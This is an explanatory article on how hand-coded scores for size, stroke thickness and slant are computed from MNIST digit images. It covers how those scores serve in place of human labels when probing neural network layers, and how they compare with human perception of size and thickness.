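# Computed scores for size, stroke thickness and slant as substitutes for human labels when probing neural networks

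## What a concept score is and what probing does with it

A concept score is a number that a fixed, hand-coded procedure computes from an image to measure how much of a human concept the image shows, such as how large a digit is, how thick its strokes are, or how far it leans. Researchers use these scores to test whether a neural network has learned the concept. They run many images through the network, record the numbers it computes along the way, and check whether those numbers predict the score. This check, called probing, requires a value of the concept for every image. Asking people for these values takes time and money, while computing them from the pixels with a formula takes almost none.

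Much of this work uses MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28×28 pixels, stored as 784 brightness values, and belongs to one of ten classes, 0 to 9. The set is small and old, but researchers still use it. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025), for example, identifies its easiest pair of digits to tell apart (0 and 7) and its hardest (7 and 9), and compares networks trained on easy and hard tasks. MNIST is particularly useful for probing because, as Castro, Tan and colleagues point out in *Morpho-MNIST* (2019), its shapes are simple enough to measure directly from the image. They supply a set of such measurements, and note that the makers of MNIST scaled every digit to fit a box of 20×20 pixels, which matters for any score of size.

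### Fitting a probe

A network trained on MNIST passes the 784 values through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations, which are the layer's representation of the image. A probe is a small second model that predicts the concept's value from one layer's activations. It is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each activation z by a weight w, adds up the results and adds a constant b.

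prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

To fit the probe, the researcher keeps the network fixed and chooses the probe's weights and constant to minimize the squared differences between its predictions and the scores over a set of training images. A good fit on those images proves little, because a probe with as many weights as there are training images can usually reproduce any list of scores, even random numbers. The researcher therefore tests the probe only on images not used for training. If it predicts the concept on those images, the concept is decodable from that layer.

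The usual yardstick is R², the share of the score's variance that the predictions account for. With c for the score of an image, g for the probe's prediction and c̄ for the mean score of the test images:

R² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Suppose a layer has only two units, and a probe fitted on other images has weights 2 and −1 and constant 1. The invented numbers below show this probe applied to five held-out digits, with stroke thickness in pixels as the score.

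| Image | Activations | Thickness score | Prediction | Squared error | Squared distance of score from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| B | 1.0, 1.0 | 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1.0, 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| D | 2.0, 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| E | 2.5, 1.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.25 | 4 |

The squared errors add up to 1 and the squared distances from the mean add up to 10, so R² is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. A probe that predicted the mean, 3, for every image would get 0. On held-out images, R² can also be negative. For example, predictions in exactly the reverse order, from 5 for A down to 1 for E, give −3.

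R² also depends on how much the score varies across the images. If the five thicknesses had run only from 2 to 4 pixels in half-pixel steps, the same errors would have given an R² of 0.6. A low R² for the height of MNIST digits may therefore be due more to the 20×20 box, which leaves little variation in height, than to the network.

The probe's weights also form a concept vector, here (2, −1), which is the direction in the space of activations along which the prediction rises fastest. In *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018) fitted such vectors to a network that detects tumours in breast tissue, using measurements like the average area of the cell nuclei in an image. They used R² to decide which vectors were worth examining. For one shape measure, the Euler coefficient, R² was unstable and close to zero on average,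 and they concluded that its vector might be just a random direction.

A concept vector with a high R² can still give weight to a unit that the concept does not affect. Suppose that in the toy network thicker strokes raise only the first activation, while slant raises the first by one and the second by two. The probe's weight of −1 on the second unit then serves only to cancel the effect of slant (2×1 − 1×2 = 0). Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, separate the direction used to read a concept out, (2, −1) in this example, from the direction in which the concept changes the activations, (1, 0). To see how a network's output responds when a concept grows stronger, they change the activations along the second direction, which a probe's weights do not directly provide.

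### Where the values come from

The fitting works the same way wherever the target numbers came from. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), a study of a chess-playing network, accordingly defines a concept as any user-chosen function that takes the network's input and returns a real number. For MNIST, the input is 784 pixel values. For a yes-or-no concept, the function returns only 1 or 0.

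Under this definition, the concept is the function, and the word attached to it is only a name. Two thickness formulas that give different scores for even one digit image are different concepts, even if both are called "thickness". Human labels come without a formula. De Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) observe in *On the Performance of Concept Probing* that the labelled examples then define the concept.

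Researchers get their values from at least six kinds of source, which differ in cost and in the images they can cover.

| Source of the value | Cost | Natural images | A model's own generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | People's time, anew for each concept | Yes | Yes, but every new batch needs new labels |
| Generative factors | None beyond the program that makes the images | No | No |
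| Scores computed from pixels | Writing the formula once | Yes, if the shape separates cleanly from its background | Yes, on the same condition |
| Examples drawn by a program | Writing the drawing program | Only through a probe fitted to the drawings | Only through such a probe |
| One code per class | One row of a table per class | Yes, if the class is known | Only if the class is known |
| Vision-language model | A phrase per concept and a run of the model per image | Yes | Yes |

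The other sources are substitutes for human labels, which contain many mistakes themselves. CUB, a widely used collection of bird photographs, has labels for attributes such as a striped head or a yellow belly. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues rechecked a subset of the labels for eleven of these attributes and found that 18.2% were wrong. Nearly all the errors (93.4%) marked a feature as present when it was absent. Probes that used the original labels lost 13.1% of their accuracy. Flipping a random fifth of the labels reduced accuracy by only 9.3% on average across all the networks tested, presumably because random errors partly cancel out, unlike one-sided ones.

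The same experiments suggest that human labels cost less than people often assume. With 250 labelled images, probes reached on average 97.3% of their best accuracy, at least for concepts relevant to the network's task. A few hundred yes-or-no judgements per concept is a manageable expense, so saving money alone would be a fairly weak reason to use formulas.

Generative factors, the settings a program used to draw an image, require no human judgement. In the dSprites dataset, a program drew black-and-white images of three simple shapes, each with a chosen location, orientation and size. These settings are exact, but they can differ from what people see. A square turned through 90° looks the same, although its recorded orientation has changed. The settings also exist only for images the program made, which is why Castro and colleagues describe the reliance on synthetic datasets as a serious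 limitation. A researcher can use known settings to study how a model represents the images it receives, but a new image produced by the model has no recorded settings.

A score computed from pixels can be applied to digits generated by a network as well as handwritten ones. For stroke thickness, Castro and colleagues trace the centre line of the digit and average the width of the ink along it. *LeapFactual* (2025), a method for altering an image until a classifier's output changes, relies on such scores in its evaluation on digits, which compares thickness, length, slant, width and height with their true values.

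Formulas are also used to score images other than digits, and a score's name may not match what it measures. *Steering Generative Models for Accessibility* (2026) estimates the stroke width of pictograms, divides it by the image height, and converts the result into a score that peaks in a middle range and falls for very thin or very thick strokes. A high "relative stroke thickness" therefore means that the strokes are comfortable to look at. Anyone who probed a network with this score as a measure of thickness would draw the wrong conclusion.

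Computing a score from photographs may take a lot of human work, because someone may first have to outline the object being measured. The area of a cell nucleus, for example, is a simple pixel count once the nucleus has been outlined, and Graziani and colleagues could compute it because they had a dataset with more than 21,000 annotated outlines. Digits are bright ink on a dark ground, so a simple brightness threshold can outline them.

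Some concepts are hard to put into a formula but easy to draw. In *Attack logics, not outputs* (October 2026), Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues wanted to probe MNIST networks for lines, curves, circles, semicircles, right angles and crossings. They wrote a program that draws these shapes on a 112×112 canvas, varies their length or radius, rotates and shifts them, and shrinks the result to 28×28 pixels. They made 1,500 images per concept. A probe fitted to such drawings may pick up features that handwriting doesn't share, so they mixed some of the original data into the training images to reduce this risk. The program also determines what counts as an example of each concept. For instance, one of its settings for a semicircle is an arc of 300°, which few people would label a semicircle.

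The method that takes the least work gives every member of a class the same value. In *Continual Learning Without Continual Training* (2026), Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo wrote a table of seven yes-or-no concepts, such as loop, vertical stroke and diagonal stroke, for the 26 letters of the alphabet. Its 182 entries cover the 39,000 letter images they used. But the entries describe lowercase forms, and the images include capitals. A capital A has two diagonals and a crossbar, but it gets the code for a lowercase a, which has a curve and a loop and no diagonal or horizontal strokes. The table also has only 20 distinct codes for the 26 letters, so some letters, such as a and o, have the same code.

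A similar table for digits lists every 7 as having a diagonal stroke, but Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that many 7s in MNIST lack one. The method doesn't work for size, thickness or slant, because these vary from one 7 to another.

Vision-language models can compute concept values without formulas or human labels. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, converts an image into one list of numbers and a phrase into another. The similarity of the two lists, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, serves as the value of the concept that the phrase describes. This works on any image and for any concept that can be put into words, but it is less certain that the value reflects what the phrase means. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared values from such models with expert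 annotations on three datasets and found that the two can differ noticeably, even when experts had written the phrases. Dankworth and colleagues identify terms for similar shapes, such as circle and octagon, as a weakness.

### Why formulas appeal, and what they leave open

Computed scores have several advantages over these alternatives. Once the code is written, scoring takes almost no effort, whether for 70 images or 70,000, and researchers can add scores to an experiment that finished years ago. The same image always gets the same score, in every laboratory. The scores are continuous, which suits concepts that vary by degree. Graziani and colleagues make this point about medicine, where many diagnostic concepts are measurements and yes-or-no labels fit them badly. If a formula gives a digit an odd thickness, anyone can also follow its steps by hand to see why, which isn't possible with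 CLIP.

None of this guarantees that the score matches the human concept. A probe that predicts a thickness score with an R² of 0.9 shows that the layer's activations carry information about the output of one formula. Three more questions must be answered before we can claim that the network has learned what people mean by "thick".

The thickness score may not match the human concept of thickness. The formula averages over the whole line, while people might judge thickness by the heaviest part of a stroke or relative to the size of the digit.

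Even if a layer's activations predict the thickness score, the network may encode only something correlated with thickness. Thick digits contain more ink, so a layer that encoded only total brightness would still predict the score to some extent. McGrath and colleagues say their own probes measure correlation, not any form of causation.

Thickness may also be the wrong concept to probe for. The network may sort digits by a property that nobody has written a formula for, and probes for size, thickness and slant would miss it even if they all scored well.

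## How size, thickness and slant are computed from a digit image

A digit in MNIST is at most 20 pixels tall, and its strokes may be only two or three pixels wide, so an error of one pixel can change a thickness score by a third or a half. To reduce such errors, Castro and colleagues process every image in four steps before measuring it. They then compute stroke length, stroke thickness, slant, width and height. None of these scores is called "size", so a researcher who wants a size score has to pick one of them or combine several. The choice matters because a 1 can be as tall as a 0 and still take up much less room.

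### From grey pixels to a centre line

The program first enlarges the image from 28×28 to 112×112 pixels. It fills in the new pixels by bicubic interpolation, which fits smooth curves through the neighbouring brightness values, and then blurs the result slightly. This adds no information, but it makes better use of the grey pixels along the edges of a stroke. The original scans were pure black and white, and the greys appeared when the digits were shrunk (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the lost shrinking procedure, drawing on an old piece of code that calculates exactly how much each new pixel overlaps the old ones. The brightness of an edge pixel is therefore roughly the fraction of its area that ink covered. On the finer grid, the edge of a stroke can run through the middle of an original pixel instead of having to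 follow its border.

Next, the program classifies each pixel as ink or background, using a threshold at half the image's brightness range. For most digits this is 128 on the scale from 0 to 255. For a faint digit whose brightest pixel is 120, the threshold is 60, while a fixed threshold of 128 would erase the digit. But each image has only one threshold, so a faint part of an otherwise bright digit can still fall below it and leave a gap in the stroke.

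Yadav and Bottou found that MNIST has far more pixels with a value of exactly 128 than their reconstruction does, and they could not think of a simple procedure that would explain the excess. Code that applies the threshold to the original pixels, without enlarging the image first, can therefore give different results depending on whether it counts pixels "above 128" or "128 and above" as ink.

The third step computes the distance transform, which is the straight-line distance from each ink pixel to the nearest edge of the stroke. These distances are small along the edges and rise to a ridge in the middle. The fourth step traces the ridges to get the skeleton, the thin centre line whose points are equally far from two or more edges. Each point on the skeleton is the centre of a circle that just fits inside the stroke, and the distance transform gives that circle's radius.

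Castro and colleagues also shrank the black-and-white digits back to 28×28 pixels and found them almost indistinguishable from the originals. This is decent evidence that thresholding removes little of a digit's shape.

### Stroke length and thickness

The skeleton approximates the path of the pen, so its length estimates how far the pen travelled. The program adds up the distances between neighbouring skeleton pixels, counting 1 for a horizontal or vertical step and √2 (about 1.41) for a diagonal one. Counting pixels would be easier, but the measured length would then depend on the stroke's direction. A horizontal line and a diagonal line of ten pixels each would get the same count, although the distance from the first pixel to the last is 9 for the horizontal line and 12.7 for the diagonal one.

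For thickness, the program looks up the distance transform at every skeleton pixel. That value is half the local width of the stroke, so the score is twice the average:

thickness = 2 × (sum of the distance values on the skeleton) / (number of skeleton pixels)

A straight vertical bar three pixels wide shows why the enlargement matters. *Recognizing Handwriting Styles in a Historical Scanned Document Using Unsupervised Fuzzy Clustering* (2022) takes stroke width as twice the distance from a centre pixel to the nearest background pixel (value zero). Across the bar, the distances to the background are 1, 2 and 1. The skeleton runs down the middle column, so the thickness score is twice 2, or 4, which is a third too high.

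After an ideal fourfold enlargement the bar is 12 pixels wide. The distances now run 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and back down from 6 to 1. The skeleton follows one of the two middle columns, the distance there is 6, and the score is 12. Dividing by four gives 3 original pixels, which is correct. The same calculation for other widths, ignoring the ends of the bar, gives:

| True width (pixels) | Score at native resolution | Score after ideal enlargement, in original pixels |
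|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 |

At native resolution, bars one and two pixels wide get the same score, and so do bars three and four pixels wide. A probe trained on these scores would learn thickness in two-pixel steps. Some error remains after the image is enlarged, because a stroke 13 pixels wide on the fine grid still scores 14, but this is only a quarter of an original pixel too much.

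Square stroke ends also lower the score, because the skeleton splits at each end into two branches that run into the corners, where the distances fall towards zero and reduce the average. If the bar above is 20 original pixels long and has square ends, its score drops from 3 to about 2.7. Pen strokes tend to have rounded ends, which produce no such branches, so the effect on real digits should be smaller.

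A cruder method skips the distance transform. One answer in *how to get thickness of any character* (2016), a programming forum thread, suggests dividing the area of the ink by the number of skeleton pixels. This works for vertical and horizontal strokes. But the skeleton of a steep, leaning stroke has only one pixel per row, so the pixel count is lower than the stroke's length and the computed thickness is too high, by 17% at a lean of 31° and 41% at 45°. Slanted digits would therefore score as thicker than upright ones written with the same pen. Dividing by the summed distances between neighboring skeleton pixels, instead of the pixel count, removes most of this error.

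### Slant

The slant score depends on where the ink lies, and the skeleton plays no part in it. The program first finds the ink's centre of mass, at column ī and row j̄, with rows numbered from the top. It then computes three sums over all pixels, called second-order image moments, in which x is the value of the pixel at column i and row j (1 for ink and 0 for background):

S11 = Σ x (i − ī)²

S12 = Σ x (i − ī)(j − j̄)

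S22 = Σ x (j − j̄)²

S11 is large when the ink spreads far sideways, and S22 is large when it spreads far up and down. S12 is negative if the ink moves to the left as we go down the page, as it does in a forward-leaning digit. The slant is

α = arctan(−S12 / S22)

and the minus sign makes a forward lean positive. Readers who know regression will recognise S12/S22 as the slope of the straight line that best predicts a pixel's column from its row.

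For example, a stroke might have one pixel in each of rows 1 to 5, in columns 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 from top to bottom. Its mean row is 3 and its mean column is 2.

| Row | Column | Row minus mean | Column minus mean | Product | Row difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 4 |
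| Sum | | | | −6 (S12) | 10 (S22) |

So α = arctan(6/10), or about 31° forward. The top and bottom rows contribute four of the six units in S12 because ink far from the middle counts most.

The angle describes a shear, which slides each row sideways by an amount proportional to its distance from the middle row. To straighten the stroke in the example, we slide each row by 0.6 pixels for every row between it and the middle, counting the row itself. This moves the top row 1.2 pixels to the left and the bottom row 1.2 pixels to the right, and S12 becomes zero. A shear also turns upright type into slanted type. When a 7 is sheared, its stem leans over, but its top bar stays level and its height stays the same. A rotation would tilt the bar as well.

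Researchers who want the angle of a rotation use the principal axis instead, the direction in which the ink spreads out most. Its angle from the vertical, with forward again positive, is

½ arctan(−2·S12 / (S22 − S11))

as long as the ink spreads more vertically than horizontally. When it spreads more horizontally, the formula gives the other axis, at right angles to the principal one, which is now nearer the vertical. LeCun and colleagues describe a way of straightening digits that also uses the axis closest to the vertical.

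For a thin stroke, the shear angle and the axis angle hardly differ. For a round digit such as a 0 they can differ enormously, as three invented sets of moments show:

| Shape | S11 | S12 | S22 | Shear angle | Axis angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five-pixel stroke | 4 | −6 | 10 | 31° forward | 32° forward |
| Round digit, slightly taller than wide | 9 | −1 | 10 | 6° forward | 32° forward |
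| Round digit, slightly wider than tall | 11 | −1 | 10 | 6° forward | 32° backward |

The two round digits have almost the same shape and the same slight shear, but their axis angles differ by 63°. Their ink spreads nearly equally in all directions, so a tiny change in width can rotate the axis by a large angle. If the axis angle is used as a slant score for MNIST, the scores for 0s are likely to be mostly noise.

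The shear angle depends on the shape of the digit as well as on the writer's slant. Suppose a 7 has a bar of five pixels across the top and a vertical stem running down from the right-hand end for four more rows. The bar puts a lot of ink at the top left, so S12 is positive (11.1, against an S22 of 18.9) and the score is about 30° backward, even though the stem is upright. Comparing slant scores among 7s therefore makes sense, but the difference between the scores of a 7 and a 1 partly reflects the shapes of the two digits.

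Slant accounts for a good deal of the variation among handwritten digits, and engineers removed it from images long before anyone probed for it. LeCun and colleagues list results in which straightening the digits first cut the error rate of a linear classifier from 12.0% to 8.4%, and that of a method that labels each digit by its nearest neighbours in the training set from 5.0% to 2.4%.

Relative error is an awkward measure for slant, because slant can be zero or negative. *LeapFactual* divides the error in each score by the true value and drops the sign. Reading a slant of 1° as 3° is then a 200% error, while reading 30° as 32° is a 7% error. The average therefore mostly reflects errors on digits that are nearly upright.

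### Width, height and overall size

If width is measured by drawing an upright rectangle around the digit, slant increases the measured width. For example, shearing a 1 that is 20 pixels tall and 3 pixels wide forward by 31° moves its top 12 pixels to the right relative to its bottom, so the rectangle grows from 3 to 15 pixels wide. A probe trained to predict this width would then largely be detecting slant.

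Castro and colleagues avoid this by fitting a parallelogram with a horizontal top and bottom and sides that lean at the angle α. For the sheared 1, the horizontal distance between the leaning sides is still 3 pixels. The program sweeps a horizontal line down the image and places the top edge where the line has passed 1% of the ink and the bottom edge where it has passed 99%. It places the sides the same way, by sweeping a line tilted at α from left to right. Each pair of opposite edges therefore encloses 98% of the ink, a figure Castro and colleagues found accurate and robust.

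Leaving out the outermost 1% of the ink on each side keeps a stray speck from stretching the box, but it also makes the scores depend slightly on where the ink is. If a digit has 100 pixels of ink, the program cuts off one pixel's worth at the top. This removes a full row if the top of the digit is a vertical stroke one pixel wide, but only a tenth of a row if it is a horizontal bar ten pixels long.

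Some scores still depend on slant, even with the parallelogram. If two 1s have the same height and one leans by 31°, the leaning one has a 17% longer stroke. Castro and colleagues describe their five measurements only as "largely independent", which seems fair.

The crudest measure of size is total ink, which takes one line of code to compute. For a simple stroke, total ink is roughly length times thickness, multiplied by brightness if the code adds up grey values. A stroke 40 pixels long and 2 wide has the same ink as one 20 pixels long and 4 wide, so the score cannot distinguish a large thin digit from a small thick one. It works tolerably where thickness hardly varies. In MNIST, however, thickness varies a lot and height very little, so within any one class of digit, total ink is closer to a measure of thickness than of size.

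### How MNIST's preparation affects the scores

Height varies so little because each MNIST digit was scaled to fit the 20×20 box without changing its proportions. Most digits are taller than they are wide, so they end up 20 pixels tall however large the person wrote them. Digits that are wider than they are tall come out shorter. For example, a digit 50 pixels wide and 40 tall becomes 20 wide and 16 tall. Because the box was upright, a strong slant can also make a digit wider than it is tall and so reduce its scaled height.

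Scaling a digit also changes the thickness of its strokes. *EMNIST* (2017), a larger collection of letters and digits made from the same scans, points out that the characters in the original 128×128 pixel scans differed a lot in size. Suppose two people use the same pen, which leaves a line 6 pixels wide in the scan, and write digits 40 and 80 pixels tall. After both are scaled to 20 pixels tall, the 40-pixel digit has strokes 3 pixels wide and the 80-pixel digit has strokes 1.5 pixels wide. The smallest digits had to be enlarged, and Yadav and Bottou worked out that the original program did this by doubling their resolution and then reducing them to 20×20.

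For a digit that is taller than wide, then,

thickness in MNIST ≈ 20 × (width of the line in the scan) / (height of the digit in the scan)

Castro and colleagues acknowledge this, listing the rescaling as a cause of variation in thickness, along with the pen and the force of the writer's hand. The score is still correct, because the network receives only the rescaled image, where the strokes of the small digit really are thicker. But nobody can tell from the score who pressed harder. No formula applied to MNIST can recover how large people originally wrote either, so a size probe on MNIST can at most find the differences in shape that survived the scaling.

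The scaling also makes it risky to compare scores across datasets. *EMNIST* lets each character fill as much of the 28×28 frame as possible, so the same handwritten digit will usually be larger there than in MNIST, with thicker strokes. The 16×16 digit images in USPS come already straightened. When Castro and colleagues applied their procedure to USPS, they found that the remaining slants were within about 1° of upright, and they left slant out. A probe for slant would have almost nothing to predict on those images.

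Other quirks of the preparation matter less. Yadav and Bottou found that a rounding error leaves the average MNIST digit half a pixel off centre, which doesn't affect the five scores because they don't depend on the digit's position in the frame. They also found faint repeating patterns inside thick strokes, caused by a small defect in the shrinking code. These patterns are too weak to matter at a half-range threshold, but they slightly change the sum of the grey values.

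### Editing an image to change its score

The same tools can also change a digit. To thicken it, the program turns every pixel within a distance r of the ink into ink in the enlarged black-and-white image, an operation called dilation. To thin it, the program removes every ink pixel within r of the background, which is called erosion. Both operations move each edge of the stroke by r, so its width changes by 2r. The program then shrinks the image back to 28×28.

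Castro and colleagues set the radius r in proportion to the digit's measured thickness, so that every digit changes by about the same percentage. They chose a 100% increase for thickening and a 70% decrease for thinning. A stroke 3 pixels wide in the original image is 12 pixels wide on the enlarged grid. Thickening it with a radius of 6 makes it 6 original pixels wide, and thinning it with a radius of about 4.2 leaves about 0.9 original pixels. Castro and colleagues judge that most of the edited digits look very plausible.

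These edits are useful because the experimenter knows what changed, but they change more than thickness. Dilation pushes the outline outwards on every side, so the thickened digit in this example is also 3 pixels taller and 3 pixels wider, and a loop with a gap of less than 3 pixels closes up. Castro and colleagues observe that thicker digits tend to be taller in the data that includes these edits. Erosion removes any part of a stroke narrower than 2r, which here is 70% of the digit's average thickness, so a digit with one thin stretch can break into pieces.

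*Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) extends the method so that a researcher can set thickness to a chosen value. The program divides the target thickness by the digit's measured thickness and sets the amount of dilation or erosion from this ratio. The paper also measures brightness, as the median value of the pixels that count as ink, and changes it by rescaling all the pixel values in the image. It then builds a version of MNIST in which thickness determines brightness, apart from some random noise. Without the noise, strokes 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 pixels thick would have brightness values of about 87, 160 and 232. In ordinary datasets, the relationship between two concepts is rarely known this precisely.

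Castro and colleagues also make local edits. One swells the stroke around a random point on the skeleton. Another cuts three breaks, each 1.5 pixels wide, away from the tips and forks of the stroke. They make several breaks because a single one could easily pass for a natural gap between strokes. Local damage is hard to detect from the five scores, since thickness is averaged over the whole skeleton and a bulge in one place changes it only slightly.

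### Where the measurements become unreliable

Low resolution limits what can be measured in these images. Enlarging a digit helps to locate an edge, but it cannot restore a gap or a thin stroke that was blurred away when the image was shrunk. Castro and colleagues therefore used only a few scores. They expected more complex scores to be noisy and to overlap with those they already had. For instance, a formula for the sharpness of a corner or the roundness of a loop would depend on a handful of pixels.

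The other limit they discuss affects images produced by a network, which may not show a digit. The formulas still return numbers for any image that contains some ink. A shapeless blur about the size of a digit gets a normal width and height. A solid disc 12 pixels across has a skeleton of about one point, so its computed thickness is about 12 pixels and its computed stroke length is close to zero.

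The disc would be easy to detect, because no real digit combines such a thick stroke with almost no length. Castro and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the joint distribution of the scores (which combinations of values occur together) with that of real digits. This works well for detecting a model that produces mostly nonsense, but is less useful for deciding whether to trust the scores of one image, since a malformed digit can have ordinary values on all five. Castro and colleagues also expect scores based on image moments to stay reliable on blurry images, at least for the location and scale of simple shapes. A skeleton is more fragile, because a small gap or bump in the outline can split it or add a branch. So slant is probably safer to use than stroke length on generated digits.

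## What people mean by big, thick and slanted

A score can measure a quantity to within a fraction of a pixel and still differ from a person's judgement of the digit. For thickness, the known disagreement is a few per cent. For slant, the score can indicate a lean in the opposite direction from the digit's main stroke. Size is the least clear of the three, because people don't agree on which quantity the word refers to.

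### Which quantity is "size"?

"Big" can mean height, enclosed area, amount of ink or stroke length, and these measures can rank two digits differently. For example, a thin, wide 0 and a bold 1 might both be 20 pixels tall. The 0 is 14 pixels wide with a 1.5-pixel stroke, and the 1 is a single bar, 5 pixels wide with rounded ends.

| Quantity (in pixels) | Thin, wide 0 | Bold 1 | Bigger digit |
|---|---|---|---|
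| Height | 20 | 20 | Tie |
| Height plus width | 34 | 25 | 0 |
| Area inside the outer outline | 220 | 95 | 0 |
| Ink | 74 | 95 | 1 |
| Stroke length | 49 | 15 | 0 |

Either ranking is defensible, since the 0 takes up more of the page and the 1 has more ink. Stroke length is probably the least natural reading of "big". A 2 with a looped foot scores higher than a plain 2 of the same height and width, and Castro and colleagues describe stroke length as a measure of shape complexity.

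Psychologists have measured how judged size grows with physical area, mostly with discs and squares. They usually fit the results with a power law, which S. S. Stevens proposed in the middle of the twentieth century:

judged size = k × (physical area)ᵃ

The constant k only sets the units. Doubling the area doubles the judged size if the exponent a is 1, multiplies it by 1.62 if a is 0.7, and multiplies it by 1.41 if a is 0.5. Doubling a square's area also multiplies its side by 1.41, so someone who judges squares by their sides, or discs by their diameters, will produce an exponent of 0.5.

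*Size judgment* (Macmillan, Moschetto and colleagues, 1974) collected exponents from earlier studies, including Stevens and Guirao (1963) and M. Teghtsoonian (1965), and added two experiments with circles. In *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), 105 people recruited online estimated the area of a square as a percentage of the largest square the display allowed.

| Task | Exponent |
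|---|---|
| Produce squares to match given numbers (Stevens and Guirao) | 0.67 and 0.72 |
| Rate the "size" of circles (Teghtsoonian) | 0.76 |
| Rate the "area" of circles (Teghtsoonian) | 1.03 |
| Rate circles after the reference circle has gone (Macmillan and colleagues, second experiment) | 0.70 to 0.75 |
| Rate circles with the reference circle in view (same experiment) | 0.80 to 0.97 |
| Estimate a square's area as a percentage (Lee and colleagues) | 0.42 |

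Much of this spread comes from how people interpreted the question. The participants who rated "area" reported estimating a length and squaring it, which explains why their exponent is close to 1. In the first experiment of Macmillan and colleagues, sixteen people received ordinary instructions to say how large each circle looked. Ten of them said afterwards that they had judged a length, so they took "large" to mean something closer to "wide", and their exponents were between 0.55 and 0.59.

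Lee and colleagues' participants may have done the same. With an exponent of 0.42, a square with a quarter of the maximum area gets an estimate of about 56%, while someone who reported its side length would say 50%, so the experiment can't distinguish people who misjudge area from people who judge the side instead. *The Folded Paper Size Illusion* also suggests that people have trouble judging two dimensions at once. Its participants strongly underestimated the area of a large sheet next to a small one, unless two sides of the sheets lined up so that the small one visibly covered half of the large one.

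None of these exponents should be treated as a constant of human vision. *On the difficulty to think in ratios* (Mertens, Mertens and Lerche, 2021) reviews evidence that exponents fall as the range of stimuli widens and change with the position of the reference in that range. In the paper's own experiments, on brightness and redness, the curves became straighter once participants no longer had to answer in ratios.

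The exponent also changes only the spacing of the scores, not their order. If physical area and judged size differed in no other way, a researcher could approximate people's ratings by raising each area to the power 0.7. Shape is a bigger problem because it does change the order. *Biases in the Perceived Area of Different Shapes* (Pisu, Mehraeen and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments, each with 35 people, who saw two shapes at a time and chose which had the larger area. At equal area, a three-pointed star looked about 41% larger than a disc. An upright rectangle eight times as tall as it was wide looked 22% larger than a square, which suggests that a 1 may look bigger than a more compact digit with the same area of ink.

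Researchers disagree about the rule behind such judgements. Yousif and Keil argue that people add height and width instead of multiplying them (*Area, not number, dominates estimates of visual quantities*, 2020). A 10×10 square and a 5×20 rectangle both have an area of 100, but height plus width is 20 for the square and 25 for the rectangle, so the rectangle should look bigger. In one experiment, about 100 people compared the total area of two sets of discs, and the summed dimensions predicted their choices while the true area did not.

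The rule does less well for single shapes. A disc with the area of a 10×10 square has a diameter of 11.3, so its sum is 22.6 and the square's is 20, but participants in the study by Pisu and colleagues saw the disc as smaller. Their model combines six measurements, starting with the radius of the smallest circle that encloses the shape, and accounts for 96% of the variation across 22 combinations of shape and orientation. It fits much better than the rule but doesn't explain why people see area this way.

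Most MNIST digits are 20 pixels tall, so ranking them by the sum of height and width is almost the same as ranking them by width. Width may therefore be a better substitute for judged size than total ink. This is a guess, because all these experiments used filled shapes and none tested whether people count the hole in a 0 as part of its size.

Ratings from OpenAI's multimodal model GPT-5.5 would be a poor replacement for those of people who judge size by width, because the model's ratings closely follow physical area. In *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up of GPT-5.5's Implicit Reading of Visual Encoding*, Yang and Chen (2026) showed the model a reference image followed by a target, and asked it for a number for each. For circles, squares and three other kinds of image, the exponents were between 0.985 and 1.001. The usual human exponent is 0.7, but the difference is partly due to the set-up,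 because GPT-5.5 saw the reference in the same conversation, and people with the reference in view also came close to 1.

### Thickness depends on direction

Type designers have long believed that a horizontal line looks thicker than a vertical line of the same width, and they draw letters to compensate. *A Thickness Illusion* (de Waard, Van der Burg and Olivers, 2019) appears to report the first experimental test of this belief.

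In the first experiment, 28 people each completed 520 trials. On each trial they saw one vertical and one horizontal line and pressed a key to report whether the two were equally thick. One line was always 50 screen pixels thick, and the other varied from 32 to 68. The vertical line had to be 5.4% thicker for the two to look equally thick, and 27 of the 28 people showed this bias. Vertical lines also look longer than they are, and so perhaps thinner in proportion, but this doesn't explain the bias, which was about the same whether the horizontal line was the shorter or the longer of the two.

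The second experiment recruited 30 volunteers but excluded one who had taken part in the first. The two lines now formed an L inside an oval frame that was either wide or tall. The average bias was 2.6%, about half as large as before, and it was 2.3 times as large in the wide frame as in the tall one. The same people overestimated the length of vertical lines by 3.9%. In the wide frame, people with a larger length illusion tended to have a larger thickness illusion, but the correlation was weak (absolute value 0.32).

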